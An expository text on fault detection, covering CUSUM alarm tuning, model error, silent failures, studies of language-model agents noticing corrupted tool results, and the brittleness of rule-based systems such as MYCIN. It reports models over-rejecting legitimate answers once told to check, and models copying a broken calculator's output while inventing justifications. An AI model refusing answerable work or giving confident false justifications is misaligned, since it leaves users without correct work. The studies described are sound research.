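The statistics software from JMP gives the same two CUSUM figures for a healthy process and for a shift of one standard deviation. At one sample a second, the CUSUM raises about 186 false alarms a day instead of 233, and it catches the small shift in about 10 seconds instead of 44. (The tank's leak would take slightly longer, since its effect needs several seconds to build up.)

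The figure of 10 follows from the recursion. After a shift of one standard deviation, each sample adds 1 on average and the allowance removes 0.5, so the total climbs by about 0.5 a step and reaches 5 in about ten steps. In a healthy plant, the total tends to fall by 0.5 a step. Setting the allowance at half the shift makes these two drifts equal in size, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this setting detects that shift fastest for a given rate of false alarms.

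The CUSUM is slower than the threshold for shifts of three standard deviations or more, though only by a sample or so, so many engineers run both tests together. This catches large and small faults quickly but adds the false alarms of one test to those of the other. The textbook chapter also describes a *head start*, which begins the totals at half the limit instead of zero just after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. This cuts the average detection time for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 samples to 6.35, but shortens the average gap between false alarms only from 465 samples to 430.

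A false alarm every eight minutes would still be intolerable, but raising the limit of a CUSUM delays detection much less than raising a simple threshold does. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with a limit of 10 gives slightly more than one false alarm a day and detects the same shift in about 20 seconds. A simple threshold of four standard deviations gives more than five false alarms a day and takes 12 minutes to detect the shift.

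### Two alarm floods

Real plants have many more signals than the tank. A plant with 1,000 of them, each checked every second against a threshold of three standard deviations, would raise about 233,000 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a day across the whole plant would require a threshold of about 5.7 standard deviations, and a shift of one standard deviation would then go undetected for almost nine days. CUSUM tests could in theory catch the shift in about 35 seconds at the same false alarm rate.

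On the shuttle mission STS-9, a single cause set off the alarm at a comparable rate. Davis traces the 250,000 alarms in three days to a remote acquisition unit, which collected data in Spacelab, the laboratory aboard the shuttle. The alarm went off nearly once every second, about 350 times the rate from the tank's three-standard-deviation threshold.

Random noise around a sensible threshold does not produce a figure like that. Because of the unit's unforeseen sensitivity to temperature, conditions that the alarm treated as abnormal had in effect become normal. Statistical tuning could not have fixed this, because the expectation was wrong. The alarm therefore carried almost no information, because a serious fault on the second day would have set off the same alarm the crew were already hearing.

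Many of the alarms that masked one another during the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were presumably true. One fault in a power station changes pressures, temperatures and flows in many places, and each change can trip its own alarm. Higher thresholds would have removed few of these alarms, since the plant was far from its normal state. The operators needed something that grouped alarms by likely cause. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Fault Detection and Diagnosis* reports that alarm systems in the process industries have more recently begun to analyze what combinations of alarms imply.

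False alarms also lead people to explain away true ones, as the STS-2 team did with the high pH reading. A threshold that seems cautious can therefore make a plant less safe if it triggers so many false alarms that operators ignore a real one.

### When the model is wrong

All these false alarm rates are for an exact model, where prediction and measurement differ only by noise. In practice no model is exact. Suppose the tank's pump has always delivered 2 per cent less than its data sheet states. The shortfall is 0.44 litres a second, which the observer cannot distinguish from a leak of the same size. The residual settles at −2.2 litres, almost exactly one standard deviation below zero, even though nothing is wrong with the plant.

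The simple threshold would now trigger nearly 2,000 alarms a day, and the CUSUM about 8,300, because it is better at detecting small, steady shifts like this model error. If the pump instead delivered 2 per cent more than the data sheet states, the surplus would cancel out a leak of 0.44 litres a second, and the residual would stay at zero.

Chow and colleagues pointed out that a method that highlights the effects of a failure will also highlight any model error with similar effects. They looked for residuals that respond strongly to failures and weakly to model errors. For the tank, an engineer could replace the data-sheet figure with a reading from a flow meter on the inlet. The residual would then no longer depend on the pump's specified flow, but it would depend on the flow meter's accuracy and would no longer reveal that the pump was wearing out.

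Such a substitution is easy to find in a tank but not in an aircraft, so Chow and colleagues worked out a procedure for finding one. The designer lists several possible versions of the model, for example with the pump 2 per cent weak, exactly right and 2 per cent strong. A standard matrix calculation then finds the combinations of measurements that stay closest to zero across all the versions, and ranks them from most to least robust. An earlier approach by Chow and Willsky chose the check with the smallest average squared residual under the least favourable version of the model. Chow and colleagues considered that calculation much harder, and it gave a result for only one operating condition at a time.

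A check that hardly responds to anything is robust, so the most robust check is not always the best choice. For a particular failure, Chow and colleagues therefore scored each check by its squared size in the healthy models minus its squared size in the failed ones. A check is useful only if this score is negative, meaning it responds more to the failure than to the model errors. The idea of judging each source of information separately came from flight tests on NASA's F-8 research aircraft, which they regarded as by far the most successful use of such methods at the time.

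Engineers can also leave the residual alone and change the threshold. A *robust* threshold allows for the largest model error that the designer thinks possible. For the tank, this adds 2.2 litres to the original 6.7, giving 8.9. A leak must now be about 1.8 litres a second, up from 1.3, for its average effect to reach the threshold. Smaller leaks will take longer to detect, and some may go undetected until somebody sees the water.

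An *adaptive* threshold makes the allowance only when needed. The pump's error depends on how hard the pump is working, so the threshold can be 8.9 litres at full flow, 7.8 at half flow and 6.7 when the pump is off. The detector is then less sensitive only while the pump runs. This works if the designer knows where the model's errors come from. It would not have helped on STS-9, where nobody knew that the unit was sensitive to temperature.

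A CUSUM has the same problem and a similar solution. Raising the allowance from 0.5 to 1.5 stops the pump's error from building up in the total, but it also stops a one-standard-deviation shift caused by a leak from building up. Each of these adjustments makes the detector ignore some range of residuals, and a real fault can fall within that range.

### Models learned from data

*Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of the field, finds that models built from physical laws can be used under new operating conditions and need few examples of faults. But they require detailed knowledge of the equipment and careful calibration, and are hard to transfer from one variant of a machine to another. Researchers have therefore trained programs to predict healthy behaviour from recorded data, and they use these predictions in the same way as those from physical models.

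*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the idea to batteries. A neural network with some physics built into it learns how a healthy battery's voltage behaves, and the difference between predicted and measured voltage is a sign of ageing. Subtracting the prediction removes the complicated but normal changes in voltage, so the slow effects of wear stand out.

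*LaplaceDiag* (2026) is designed to show where a system has changed. Its learned model has one part that predicts from the system's past behaviour and another that describes the effect of each *actuator*, a device such as a pump or valve that acts on the plant. The method keeps the first part fixed and looks for changes in the second. If the tank's pump were worn, its command would have a weaker effect on the volume, and that change in the second part would suggest checking the pump.

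Learned models make errors, especially in conditions that were rare in the training data. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* uses an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. When their predictions differ, a large residual is weaker evidence of a fault, so a designer can widen the threshold. This adaptive threshold does not require a list of the model's weaknesses, but networks trained on the same records can all make the same error.

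Another approach penalises a network during training whenever its predictions break known physical laws. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review, lists only three studies that used this approach for fault detection.

Whatever the method, somebody has to check that the training data came from a healthy machine. If the tank was already leaking during recording, the network would learn to predict the leak, and the residual would stay close to zero.

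## Failures that give no signal

In a silent failure, the output has its normal form and carries no error message, as when the van reported the upside-down box of wine glasses as delivered. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents in online retail, similarly defines the output of an agent's tool as a silent error if it is wrong but fits the expected format and raises no exception (the signal a program normally sends when it can't finish).

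A failure can be silent at one point and obvious at another. The customer who opens the box, for example, will see the problem at once. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, therefore treats silence as a property of the whole chain from the agent through the connecting code to the outside service, which is not always the source of the failure.

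A failure can give no signal for at least three reasons. There may be no expectation about the quantity that went wrong, a controller may hide the fault by compensating for it, or the check may contain the same mistake as the thing it checks.

### Quantities nobody checks

The van missed the upside-down glasses because nobody had thought to give it an expectation about them. A program that learns its expectations has gaps too. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a detector that uses records of fault-free runs to find regularities in what each tool returns, such as a price that is always positive. On difficult tasks it flagged 79.6 per cent of silent faults and only 1.39 per cent of healthy results. When they tested it on faults from a published list of incidents in real systems, it detected only 46 per cent of those outside the kinds of regularity it could express.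 People reading output have many expectations that nobody has written down. In a production system the paper cites, a person reading the output was the first to catch 70 per cent of the silent failures.

### Controllers that hide the fault

A feedback controller measures a quantity and acts to keep it at a set value. Suppose an automatic valve keeps a factory's water tank at 10,000 litres. The valve can let in up to 30 litres a second, and the factory uses 22. A leak starts at 1 litre a second and grows by the same amount every week. The valve opens further each week to replace the lost water, so the level gauge shows nothing wrong for eight weeks. In the ninth week the leak reaches 9 litres a second. The valve is already fully open, so the tank loses 1 litre a second, and the alarm at 9,000 litres sounds about 17 minutes later.

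On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power and the uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, but it could not use the rudder, which is the normal way to counter uneven thrust. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot turned the wheel further, until it reached its limit of about 23 degrees and the aircraft began to roll to the right. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the roll had passed 60 degrees and the nose was dropping. The aircraft fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control, and two people were seriously hurt. In its 1986 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the captain's failure to monitor the flight instruments as part of the probable cause and his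 over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

The crew knew that the engine had lost power, but the autopilot masked how much correction the aircraft needed and how little more the autopilot could supply. The remedy in both cases is to compare the controller's corrections with their expected size, as well as checking the quantity it controls. Comparing the tank's inflow with the factory's consumption would have revealed the leak in the first week.

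### Checks that share the mistake

The part that a result and its check share can be harder to spot than it was in the alarm clock, which used one faulty line of code for both its date and its check. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested software that uses a catalogue service to count the records that meet certain conditions. When a count failed a consistency test, one version of the software recounted the records by another route. The researchers then tried six kinds of fault that they had written after finishing the design, and this version marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. The second route still went through the faulty service, so the fault could also spoil the recount.

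Separately written programs can also make the same mistakes, which weakens any design that relies on comparing them.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more. An agent built on one works through a task in steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a flight search, by sending a request in a fixed format and reading the reply. Its training has given it a lot of knowledge about what results should look like, although nobody writes out a list of expectations for it. These agents are a useful test of the claim that detection needs an expectation, because they often have the relevant knowledge and the open question is whether they apply it.

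Silent faults are common in the services that agents call. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them gave at least one wrong answer that looked normal. When a request misnamed a filter, ten databases ignored the filter and returned the count for the whole collection with the standard success code. In one case, that count was 691 times too large.

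### Kraishan's experiment with four faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, measured how often agents recognise that a tool call has gone wrong and what they do next. Kraishan took tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Each task runs in a simulated environment, such as a file system, a travel booking service or a car, and typically consists of five user requests. Of 400 candidate tasks, 312 met the technical requirements, and Kraishan drew a balanced random sample of 24.

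The six models formed three matched pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an *instruct* model from the same family, which answers directly. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3.

Every model attempted every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults:

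- **Timeout.** The tool reports that it took too long.
- **Missing tool.** The tool reports that it is no longer available.
- **Schema drift.** The tool rejects the request because it doesn't recognise one of the field names, as if somebody had renamed it.
- **Silent corruption.** The call succeeds, but the reply contains a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with one item missing.

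There were 240 trials for each model. Another 480 trials tested an extra instruction on the two Claude models, bringing the total to 1,920. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task, and later calls worked normally. In some trials the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault. Excluding these left 1,694 trials.

To measure detection, another language model judged whether the agent had treated a tool call's result as a problem. It read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there was a fault. Kraishan also coded a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9 per cent of 92 trials.

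| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Environment ended as in a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Call succeeded | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three faults with an explicit error had a combined rate of 91.3 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for a plausible wrong value. The 95 per cent intervals, which account for the same 24 tasks recurring throughout, are 88.3 to 94.1 and 45.7 to 71.2. Timing does not explain the gap, because timeouts and corruptions occurred at the same typical point in a task.

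Agents also objected to 26.8 per cent of successful calls, so some of their objections to corrupted results may have been unrelated to the corruption. If unrelated objections are equally likely in both cases, agents that would otherwise have raised no objection noticed the corruption only about 44 per cent of the time.

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovery was about the same. The detection gap was clearest in the Qwen3 pair, at 16.6 points. For Claude it was 6.2 points and depended on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek it was 4.0 points, which could be due to chance. The DeepSeek reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The comparison may also miss doubts that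 a reasoning model raises in its deliberation but leaves out of its reply. Three pairs of models are too few to conclude that reasoning models in general notice problems less often.

In the extra trials, Kraishan added a line telling the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This is the comparison that the detection argument requires. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the instruct model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, both within the range of chance. Detection of silent corruption alone fell from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

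### Noticing and recovering

Agents that treated the result as a problem recovered in 55.6 per cent of trials, and those that did not recovered in 55.7 per cent. This comparison mixes different kinds of fault, and corruption is both the hardest to notice and one of the easier ones to recover from. For a given kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the problem. After Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.29 and could have been due to chance.

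The study's measure of recovery explains part of this weak link. A trial counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3 per cent of the time, so three of the four faults had no clear effect on this measure. Corruption also changed only the reply, leaving the environment as a correct call would have left it. An agent could therefore misread a bank balance, tell the user the wrong figure and still count as recovered. Because the measure can miss much of the harm, the data do not show that noticing is useless.

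Kraishan, the sole author, also did the hand-coding that tested the automatic judge. The tasks are simulations, the models are small or date from 2025, and each trial allowed at most 15 tool calls, a limit that 27 per cent of trials reached. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing. The difference between explicit errors and plausible wrong values is large enough to hold despite most of these limitations, but the exact percentages may not apply to other models and tasks.

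### How far to trust a report of trouble

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 100 return silently corrupted values and the rest succeed. At Kraishan's rates, the agent would report about 59 of the corrupted results as problems, along with about 2,653 of the 9,900 good ones. A report would therefore raise the probability of corruption from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. In the invented example of the van's checks, a mismatch raised the probability of failure from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

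This calculation assumes that one call in 100 is corrupted, that no other faults occur, and that the rates from the experiment apply to every call in ordinary work. The last assumption is doubtful, because Kraishan measured the rate for successful calls at one point near the middle of each trial. Some objections to good results may also have been useful, such as those pointing out that an account held too little money for a purchase.

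The agent would have to flag only about 0.6 per cent of good results for half of its reports to be real corruptions. Fixed checks can get closer to that. At the same rate of corruption, the detector that Panthi and Abdelfattah built would flag about 80 corrupted results and 138 good ones, so about 37 per cent of its reports would be real. However, the faults in their tests were probably easier to recognise.

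### Two studies in which a warning helped

Kraishan's result for the extra instruction conflicts with earlier work. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The researchers then added two sentences to the prompt, saying that the tool could give incorrect answers and asking the model to check the tool's output. When the models also explained their reasoning, the added sentences raised accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent for GPT-3.5, from 60 to 84 for Command-R+ and from 86 to 89 for GPT-4.

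In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half of the outputs were correct. They could often identify a wrong output even when they failed to produce the right answer. When warned, however, the smaller models also tended to reject correct outputs.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found that a warning also helped in longer tasks. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and many tasks can be completed in more than one way. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and either affects only the first call or persists. When the prompt warned of possible failures, the nine models' recovery rate averaged about 37 percentage points higher for explicit faults than for silent ones. Without the warning, the models completed few of the tasks with silent faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent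 of tasks when there was no fault, but only 5.75 per cent when the first call silently returned bad data. The warning raised that to 27.75 per cent.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that the studies used different kinds of wrong values. The program that generated ToolMaze's silent faults had instructions to make them detectable by common sense, without any outside source. For example, a price might be negative, or a reply might report ten items and list none. If Kraishan's corruption changed a share price by 30 per cent, the new price might look ordinary, and an agent could check it carefully and still find nothing wrong.

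The prompts also differed. The ToolMaze prompt included instructions to consider whether fields were missing or values unreasonable, a note that other combinations of tools might work, and an explanation of when to stop and report a failure. In their own experiments on ToolMaze, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that a warning without a list of alternative tools had no measurable benefit, and that the gain returned when they restored the list. Since Zhu and colleagues measured recovery and completed tasks, some of the improvement they found may have come from the advice about what to do next.

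Another reason, Kraishan suggests, is that Sun and colleagues asked their models to assess a single result, whereas his agents had to notice an anomaly partway through a task while following a plan. His ordinary prompt also told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so even the trials without the extra line included a mild warning that a tool might not work as expected.

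### Frontier models of 2026

More capable models do not reliably avoid silent failures. Among ToolMaze's open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in completing fault-free tasks, but only 4.88 points in recovering from faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview responded best to the warning, which raised its completion rate from 6.75 to 43.25 per cent on tasks in which the first call silently returned bad data. Without faults or a warning, it completed 71.25 per cent.

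Dip and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on a harder kind of silent failure. The agent has to find out how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions, from a service that returns only a number. When the service ignores a condition, the number is wrong but nothing in the reply shows it.

The agent can still work out what to expect by asking more questions. Suppose the catalogue has 150 human samples, 60 of them from the liver. The count of human liver samples plus the count of human samples from elsewhere should equal the count of all human samples (60 + 90 = 150). If the service ignores the condition about the liver, the first two counts will both be 150 and add up to 300.

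Without any check, Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4 per cent of runs with a silent fault, Terra in 62.3 per cent and Luna in 59.0 per cent. Sol was also the most accurate of the three on fault-free tasks, at 98.6 per cent. When told to run the check themselves, all three gave few wrong answers but also few right ones, and Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks fell to 29.2 per cent. Dip and colleagues suspect that the models mostly refused to answer, which would mean that large models can over-reject too.

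When separate software ran the check and warned the agent, Sol's rate of wrong answers fell to 11.3 per cent, but Terra's fell only to 53.9 per cent and Luna's rose slightly to 63.2 per cent. All three models come from one company. The researchers added them after the planned experiments and could not release the logs.

### Having knowledge and using it as an expectation

These experiments support the premise that an observation alone does not show what should have happened. When there is an explicit error message, the agent only has to read the result of a comparison that another program has already made. When a value is corrupted, the agent has to make the comparison itself, and it was much less reliable at this in Kraishan's trials. However, an error message is also more noticeable than a wrong number, so the trials do not isolate the effect of having to make the comparison.

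Dip and colleagues used a language model as a judge that could block suspect answers. When the judge saw only the service's reply, 70.8 per cent of answers in runs with a silent fault were still wrong, compared with 74.0 per cent without a judge. When it also saw the results of extra queries, which the reply should have matched, the figure fell to 6.1 per cent.

The broken calculator experiment shows that a system can miss an error even when it has the knowledge to detect it. Sun and colleagues first tested how well each model could do the sums without a tool. With the broken calculator, accuracy was as much as 47 per cent lower than the best result without one, because models tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it. They could have calculated many of those answers themselves, but did not compare their own answer with the calculator's. Somebody who multiplies 120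 by 131 on a calculator expects a number that ends in zero before the answer appears. A model that could work this out if asked still cannot use it to detect an error until it compares that expectation with the output. In the detection argument, "hold some standard" therefore has to mean a standard that the system uses.

Even a completed comparison may not change the answer. In the catalogue experiment, seven open models received warnings that a count had failed its check, but they still reported that count in 64.4 per cent of the warned runs. The warnings had some effect, because the models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43. Adding a short statement to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent. Without the check, the same addition made almost no difference.

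## Why fixed rules break in situations nobody foresaw

A program built from stored rules is more restricted than these language models, because it can respond only in the ways its author wrote down. Many such programs do well on the cases their authors had in mind and badly on cases that differ only slightly, which researchers call *brittleness*. (A fixed goal can cause similar trouble even when every rule works.)

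### How an expert system uses its rules

An *expert system* is a program meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge of a narrow subject, usually as if-then rules. It stores facts alongside the rules, and a general program called the *inference engine* compares the two. When all of a rule's conditions match stored facts, the engine *fires* the rule, meaning it carries out the rule's action or adds its conclusion to the facts. Then it looks for the next match.

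Three invented rules could look after the factory's water tank:

- Valve rule: if the level is below 9,500 litres and the valve is shut, open the valve.
- Supply rule: if the valve is open and the inflow is zero, conclude that the mains supply has failed.
- Pump rule: if the mains supply has failed, start the reserve pump.

Suppose the level drops to 9,400 litres while the mains are off. The valve rule fires, but no water arrives, so the supply rule fires and adds a fact that no sensor reported, "the mains supply has failed". That fact matches the pump rule, which starts the reserve pump. Much of the method's appeal is that the author never had to write out this sequence.

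Suppose ice blocks most of the supply pipe and only half a litre a second gets through, while the factory uses 22. The inflow is not zero, so the program correctly follows the supply rule and leaves the reserve pump off while the tank drains. On another day, cleaners shut the valve, drain the tank and climb in. The level is below 9,500 litres and the valve is shut, so the program again follows its rules correctly and opens the valve, letting water in on top of them.

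### The argument in premises

The brittleness argument generalises from cases like these:

1. A rule fires only on the conditions its author wrote.
2. No author can list all the conditions that a complex system will meet.
3. A rule records what follows from its conditions but not why, so the program has no way to judge a near match or an exception.
4. Outside the author's list, therefore, the program does nothing or does the wrong thing, and it does not notice.

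The claim about what makes a rule fire simply describes how the inference engine works. The claim that lists are incomplete holds for a space station or a hospital, but not for noughts and crosses, where a programmer can cover every position. The claim about missing reasons needs more explanation.

Davis uses a medical rule: a college student who complains of fatigue, fever and a sore throat probably has mononucleosis (glandular fever). The rule summarises what doctors have seen, and it is useful even if nobody can explain the connection. Being a student matters here only because students are young and live close together, so a doctor would probably suspect the same illness in a young soldier who has these symptoms and lives in a crowded barracks. The rule does not include that reason, so a program using the rule has no grounds for applying it to the soldier.

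Another of his examples is a rule for patients between 17 and 21 years old. The rule almost certainly still applies to someone aged 16 years and 11 months, since bodies change gradually. A rule that a tax return is late if postmarked after 15 April has the same form, but there a single day matters. People tell the two kinds of limit apart using general knowledge that neither rule includes.

The argument's conclusion is slightly stronger than its premises support. A program can easily detect when no rule has fired, though the same test won't detect a rule that fired when it should not have.

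### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, had both problems. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, then recommended antibiotics. McCarthy reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising doctors, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases who had to perform in the same way.

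If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death, so no rule could express that a treatment would work too late.

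MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" for any bacterium it had no entry for, such as the one that causes legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was complete. That was unhelpful, but at least the doctor could see that the program had reached its limit, unlike with the cholera advice, which looked like any other recommendation.

Experts gave McCarthy different reasons why MYCIN had not gone into regular use. Some thought it would be ready to sell to doctors if somebody kept its database up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits, although he suspected that they were partly underrating the doctors. An update would have added legionnaires' disease, but it would not have corrected the cholera advice unless somebody had already noticed the mistake.

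### The landing at Warsaw

Much ordinary control software also consists of conditions and actions, although nobody would call it an expert system. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for its three means of braking:

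- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning at more than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their primary mode, worked once the wheels on both sides had reached 80 per cent of a reference speed that the braking computer calculated.

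Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress. Either the spoilers or the reversers could cause a crash if they opened in flight, so the conditions for opening them served as a proxy for the aircraft being on the ground.

A storm front was crossing the airport. The control tower had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right main gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not work, so he asked his colleague for help.

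The left gear did not touch down for another nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers began to operate only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end. One pilot and one passenger died.

For nine seconds, the aircraft was touching the runway but did not meet the conditions used to determine that it was on the ground. The extra speed contributed, since the wings were still carrying much of the weight that would have compressed the left shock absorber. Other evidence of the landing was available, but the spoiler and reverser conditions did not use it. The flight recorder shows the nose gear on the ground six seconds before the left main gear, and the altitude reading was close to zero.

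The case only partly supports the argument. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including continuing with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, and said that the design of the braking system had also affected what the crew could do. Pilots often touch down on one side first in a crosswind, so the designers had presumably considered that. But they seem not to have provided for a touchdown this fast and this uneven, with a tailwind, on a flooded runway.

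Looser conditions would also have been risky, because if a lighter load had counted as a landing, the spoilers would have been more likely to open in the air. The designers faced the same trade-off as someone setting an alarm threshold, and they accepted slower detection of real landings in return for fewer false detections.

### A fault checker for a flying backpack

NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly free of the shuttle. It had two complete control systems in case one failed. If something went wrong, the astronaut had to work out which one to shut off. Engineers wrote a prototype expert system to do this automatically. *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (Rushby and Crow, 1990) examined its code.

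The program had 104 rules, and 73 of them encoded which thrusters should fire for a given command. It detected faults by comparing these expected thrusters with the ones that were on. Its rules assumed that the astronaut gave exactly one command at a time, but the real backpack accepted several together, for example when an astronaut wanted to move and turn.

In one test the researchers gave the program a movement command and a rotation command at the same time, with settings that made little sense together. No thruster rule matched, so the program tested nothing. It still printed that side A was on, side B was on and the test case was complete. An astronaut would have concluded that the program had checked the thrusters and found no faults.

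The program went into an infinite loop when there was no command, so it could not report a fault as obvious as a thruster firing without one.

The researchers also found that the program depended on the order of its rules. When several rules match at once, the inference engine has to choose between them. The engineers used a language called CLIPS, which happened to keep the rules in the order they wrote them, and the program failed completely if certain rules changed places. The CLIPS manual warned programmers not to rely on this order. Four other rules had a setting the wrong way round, and one recorded "checking thruster" where the rest of the program used "checking thrusters", which an inference engine treats as an unrelated fact.

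Misspelt facts and reversed settings are ordinary bugs and weak evidence of brittleness. Rushby and Crow also stress that the program was a demonstration that nobody had tested exhaustively, covered a much simplified backpack, and followed a fixed procedure without the searching typical of expert systems. They reproduced its functions in about 100 lines of BASIC, compared with 1,500 in CLIPS. Their version prints an error message when it receives several commands at once. A fixed program can therefore avoid this silent failure if its author has thought of the case.

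### More rules and common sense

Writing more rules can fill any gap that somebody has found, but the list can grow quickly. The backpack has three sources of commands: the movement control, the rotation control and the gyroscopes. Suppose each gives one of six commands or none. There are then 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations, and only 18 of them contain exactly one command. The program used about four rules for each of those 18. At that rate, the 324 combinations of two or three commands would need about 1,300 more.

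A better program would need far fewer, because it could combine shorter tables, as the real backpack did. Authors also shorten their lists by leaving out of each rule anything that seems irrelevant. But the valve rule flooded the tank with the cleaners inside because it left out whether anybody was in the tank, and so applied whenever the level was low and the valve was shut.

Supplying common sense is more ambitious. It gives the program general knowledge with which to interpret its rules, mainly to make up for the missing reasons. The best-known attempt is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter a huge number of everyday facts into a computer by hand. Davis, who cites Lenat's work, thought that expert systems were brittle partly because they lacked such knowledge. One such fact can do much more than one extra rule. "Human bodies change gradually", for instance, would soften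 the age limits throughout a medical program. Davis thought that most of these facts were easy to add one at a time, and that the real difficulty was finding and representing the vast number that people use.

Common sense also has exceptions. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the same 1984 lecture, describes a logical method called *circumscription*, with which a program can conclude that a bird flies unless it has a statement to the contrary. Somebody can later add penguins as an exception, and then exceptions to the exceptions, without rewriting the existing statements. But people still have to find the exceptions, and until somebody enters the fact that penguins can't fly, the program will conclude that they can.

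An audience member complained that telling programs to have common sense was like saying he could save his air fare if he could fly. McCarthy replied that the need for common sense was not a truism, because MYCIN and chess programs did useful work without it. Common sense partly answers the brittleness argument by making near matches easier to judge, but the everyday facts it relies on form another list that nobody can be sure is complete.

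### Verification, safe defaults and people

*Verification* checks a program against its specification. It does not by itself test the specification's assumptions, because specifications omit unanticipated events. At Warsaw, the spoilers and reversers operated exactly according to their stated conditions.

Checking can do more when the possible inputs are few and known. A checker could run through all 343 combinations of backpack commands and list those for which no rule fires, which would have exposed the gap before anyone flew with the program. Such a check cannot cover a quantity that the program never receives, such as the depth of water on a runway. Programs with many interacting rules are also hard to verify. Rushby and Crow tried and failed to verify that the backpack program carried out its steps in the right order, because the order depended on behaviour that CLIPS did not guarantee.

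A *safe default* is what a program does when no other rule fires, such as "stop and call for help". The list of rules is still incomplete, but the program can notice when none of them applies. A safe default would have been an easy and effective fix for the backpack program, and MYCIN's "unrecognized response" worked in much the same way. But a default cannot help when the wrong rule fires, as in the cholera case.

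A rule's default must also be safe in situations its author did not foresee. The A320's spoilers and thrust reversers stayed shut until their conditions were met. That default is right in the air, but on the runway it disabled two of the three means of braking.

Leaving exceptions to people also disputes only the conclusion that rule-based systems fail in unforeseen situations. It treats the person and the program as one system, in which the person handles what the rules don't cover. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat a cholera patient's diarrhoea whatever MYCIN recommended, and engineers dealt with the unforeseen danger in the STS-2 fuel cell. The doctor and the engineers had time to think, enough information and the ability to act.

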